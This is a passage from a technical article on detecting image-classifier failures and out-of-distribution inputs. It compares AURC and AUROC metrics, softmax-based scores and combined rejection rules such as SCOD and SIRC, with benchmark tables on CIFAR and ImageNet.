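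Labelled ID data also make it possible to guarantee a maximum error rate. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to choose thresholds that would keep errors below 5 percent of accepted images, with 95 percent confidence. With entropy as the score, the classifier accepted 84.8 percent of the test images and mislabelled 2.1 percent of those. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution, so it does not limit the errors from unfamiliar classes.

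### Three criticisms of the usual tests

Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers evaluate detectors in ways that do not match their stated purpose. Their paper makes three criticisms.

Research on OOD detection, error detection, uncertainty estimation and when a classifier should abstain addresses the same problem, but each field uses different tests. One field's measures can exclude another's methods or put them at an unfair disadvantage. For example, a method that changes how the classifier is trained also changes which images the classifier gets wrong. If the method makes the classifier worse, it may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC for error detection.

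Most tests also leave out many causes of failure. Work on error detection mostly uses ordinary test data, while work on OOD detection uses new classes. Few tests include blurred photos, scans from another hospital or new breeds of a known animal, although these may be more common in practice than entirely new classes.

The most basic criticism concerns the label used to grade detectors. Many papers on OOD detection state the goal of catching a classifier's failures, then test whether a detector can tell two datasets apart. Jaeger and colleagues propose labeling each input by whether the classifier's prediction was wrong, rather than by which dataset the input came from.

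### The area under the risk-coverage curve

They recommend the AURC as the main measure. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate on those inputs. To compute the AURC, sort the inputs from most to least confident, find the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average these rates. In a version that Gogulapati uses,

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

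where R_k is the error rate among the k most confident inputs. Lower is better.

Here are two classifiers tested on five inputs each:

| | Predictions, most confident first | Error rates R₁ to R₅ | AURC | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 2/5 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Classifier B | right, right, right, wrong, right | 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

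A ranks its errors perfectly, but B makes only one error and has the better AURC. Jaeger and colleagues want a metric to behave this way because users care about how many errors get through, regardless of whether the classifier avoids the others or the detector catches them.

Their study includes a real case. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct class. On CIFAR-100, it had a better AUROC for errors than a method that runs the classifier 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. But the averaging method also had a more accurate classifier, and its AURC was better, at 67.0 against 72.7. (These figures and those below are multiplied by 1,000.)

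Unlike the AUROC, the AURC depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test set, because every accepted input from a new class counts as an error. It also gives much more weight to confident errors. If a classifier makes one error in five predictions, the AURC is 0.46 when that error is the most confident prediction and 0.04 when it is the least confident.

### The full range of failures

Jaeger and colleagues compared the MSP with entropy, the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis distance and several methods that need special training. They used six datasets, including tissue slides from different hospitals and photos of wild animals from automatic cameras. The tests covered ordinary test images, new kinds of a known class, 15 types of image damage at five strengths, and new classes. In the tests with new classes, they removed the misclassified ID images to measure how well a detector handles the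 new classes themselves.

None of the methods from the literature beat the simple softmax scores across this whole range. These scores include the MSP and its average over several runs of the network. The table gives the AURC for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test data | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 70.2 | 87.6 |
| New kinds of known classes | 230 | 233 |
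| Damaged images | 289 | 312 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 312 | 318 |
| New classes from SVHN | 533 | 544 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 321 | 270 |

Someone who tested only on TinyImageNet would choose the maximum logit, even though it does worse on everything else in the table. The high figures for SVHN are partly due to its size, since it adds 26,032 images to the test while the other two sets add 10,000 each.

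The softmax scores were not the best in every test. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the maximum logit outperformed the MSP on all three sets of new classes. On the tissue slides, the Deep Gamblers score had a better AURC than the MSP on ordinary test images (4.1 against 10.1) but a worse one on slides from other hospitals (218 against 143). The result therefore supports using the softmax scores by default when the likely failures are unknown, though another score may be better when they are known.

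Jaeger and colleagues computed the softmax in 64 bits, so rounding did not worsen the MSP's performance. Their convolutional networks were small even for 2022, so those results are weak evidence about the best current classifiers.

### When unfamiliarity is the target

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can be useful even when the classifier's labels are correct. If a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, the staff may want an alert before the first wrong diagnosis, so the detector should flag even a correctly labelled scan from the new machine. Some applications have no classifier. Jaeger and colleagues accept the usual way of evaluating anomaly detection, where the data may have no labels and the task is to find unusual inputs. Their criticism applies to papers whose stated purpose is to detect a classifier's failures.

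Data collection is a weaker argument for the OOD AUROC. Developers may want to find unfamiliar inputs to label and add to the training set, but Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best input to label is the one that would most reduce the retrained model's error, which is not necessarily the most unfamiliar one. For example, a selfie sent to a food classifier is unfamiliar, but labelling it would do little to help the model distinguish between soups. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty score is meant to support, since each decision has a different optimal score.

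### One rule for errors and unfamiliar inputs

A deployed classifier usually receives both difficult ID inputs and unfamiliar ones. Xia and Bouganis call the task of handling both selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. The detector should accept ID inputs that the classifier gets right and reject everything else. It does not have to tell misclassified ID inputs from OOD inputs, so it matters less that the MSP does not separate the two.

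Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, state the objective as follows. Among all rules that accept at least a share φ of ID inputs, find the one that minimises

(1 − α) × error rate on accepted ID inputs + α × share of OOD inputs accepted

The user chooses φ and α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much accepted OOD inputs matter. The share of OOD inputs in use does not appear, so the user does not need to know it.

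With p for the highest true class probability and r for the ratio of OOD to ID density, the best rule rejects the inputs with the highest values of

s(x) = (1 − p) + r × αφ/(1 − α)

To see why, suppose a rule must accept exactly a share φ of ID inputs, and consider a group of similar inputs that contains a small share e of the ID inputs. Accepting the group adds e(1 − p)/φ to the error rate and e × r to the share of OOD inputs accepted. Weighting these increases by 1 − α and α, adding them, and dividing by e(1 − α)/φ gives s(x). Since s(x) is proportional to the weighted increase per ID input accepted, the rule should accept the groups with the lowest values.

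With α = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9:

| Input | p | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| typical ID photo | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| ambiguous ID photo | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| unfamiliar photo that looks like a known class | 0.99 | 3.00 | 2.71 |

The unfamiliar photo would rank as the safest to accept if we used only the highest class probability, and the ambiguous photo would if we used only the density ratio. The combined score ranks the typical photo first.

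This rule reduces to Chow's rule at α = 0, where only the first term remains, and approaches the density ratio as α nears 1 and the second term dominates. Narasimhan and colleagues had derived a similar rule for a different objective, which limits the total share of inputs rejected.

Franc and colleagues tested the combination on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They estimated p with the MSP, and they estimated the density ratio with a linear classifier trained on the features of ID and OOD images. The table gives the objective (lower is better) in percent for α = 0.5, averaged over all values of φ.

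| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Density ratio | 14.1 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 14.0 |
| Combination | 6.1 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

On three of the five datasets, the density ratio did worse than the MSP even though it was estimated using real OOD images. An excellent OOD detector can therefore be a poor choice for this task if it doesn't account for the classifier's errors.

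### Estimating the second score

Computing the density ratio requires some information about the OOD inputs. Franc and colleagues prove that no method can learn a nearly optimal rule from ID data alone for every possible OOD distribution. The same ID data are compatible with many OOD distributions, which require different rules. A method that uses only ID data may still work well for the OOD inputs that occur in practice, but it has to rely on an assumption about them.

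Their own method, POSCOD, also uses unlabelled inputs recorded while the classifier is in use, which are a mixture of ID and OOD. It trains a second classifier to tell this mixture from known ID data. An input has a higher density ratio the more strongly it seems to belong to the mixture. With mixtures that were half OOD, the results were about as good as those in the last row of the table, from 4.2 on iNaturalist to 7.4 on NINCO. But the OOD images in the mixture came from the same datasets as those in the test, so the method could learn what each dataset looks like. The results are therefore probably too optimistic for a user who keeps receiving new kinds of OOD input, though they are a fair guide if the OOD inputs stay much the same over time.

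Xia and Bouganis need only ID data for their method, SIRC. It combines the MSP with a second score S, such as the strength of the features:

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(S − a)))

The parameter a is set to three standard deviations below the average of S on ID data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. For an input with an average S, the factor on the right is 1.05, so the ranking hardly differs from that of the MSP. The factor is 2 at three standard deviations below the average and 8.4 at five, so the second score has much effect only when it is unusually low.

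In their ResNet-50 experiments, using a measure of unusual feature directions as the second score raised the average AUROC between OOD images and correctly classified ID images from 91.0 to 92.6. The AUROC for detecting errors fell by less than 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from far-OOD data. The OOD AUROC rose by nearly nine points on random noise but did not improve on the ImageNet classes closest to the known ones.

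Heng and Soh instead compare an input's distance from training examples that the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. They report better results than existing scores under covariate shift. The method needs enough misclassified training examples for the comparison, and a network that fits its training data almost perfectly misclassifies very few of them.

### Newer tests with two thresholds

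In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) keep the two scores separate and accept an input only if each score passes its own threshold. They used the OpenOOD datasets with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a transformer for ImageNet. Their version of the AURC counts every accepted OOD input as an error and measures coverage on ID inputs only.

| Score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
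|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| Energy score | 205.8 | 345.8 | 355.9 | 214.4 |
| ReAct | 213.5 | 336.0 | 290.8 | 131.9 |
| ViM | 270.5 | 359.4 | 299.9 | 139.8 |
| MSP and ViM | 198.4 | 321.1 | 231.7 | 81.9 |

On ImageNet, none of the 18 alternatives with a single threshold beat the MSP on near-OOD data, and only one beat it on far-OOD data. This agrees with what Jaeger and colleagues found on smaller networks. But on CIFAR-100, most of the alternatives beat the MSP on far-OOD data.

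The result in the last row is better than it would be in use, because it uses the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test data at each level of coverage. Adding a second score cannot make this result worse, since its threshold can always be set low enough to accept every input.

A fairer test chose the thresholds on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images and then used MNIST as the OOD data. It measured the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted inputs that are correctly classified ID images with the share of all ID images that are both accepted and correctly classified. The F1 score was 24.4 for the MSP, 24.9 for ReAct and 26.0 for both together. With the best thresholds for MNIST, the pair would have reached 31.9. Combining the scores therefore gained 1.1 points over ReAct alone, much less than the 5.9 points lost by choosing the thresholds on a different kind of OOD data.

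Better training helped the MSP at least as much as adding a second score did. Training changes that included stronger image distortions and averaged weights lowered the MSP's AURC on CIFAR-100 from 202 to 173 with near-OOD data and from 368 to 314 with far-OOD data. Adding the best second score to the ordinary network instead gave 196 and 313. Better training helped partly because it raised the classifier's accuracy from 77.3 to 81.7 percent, which left fewer errors to detect.
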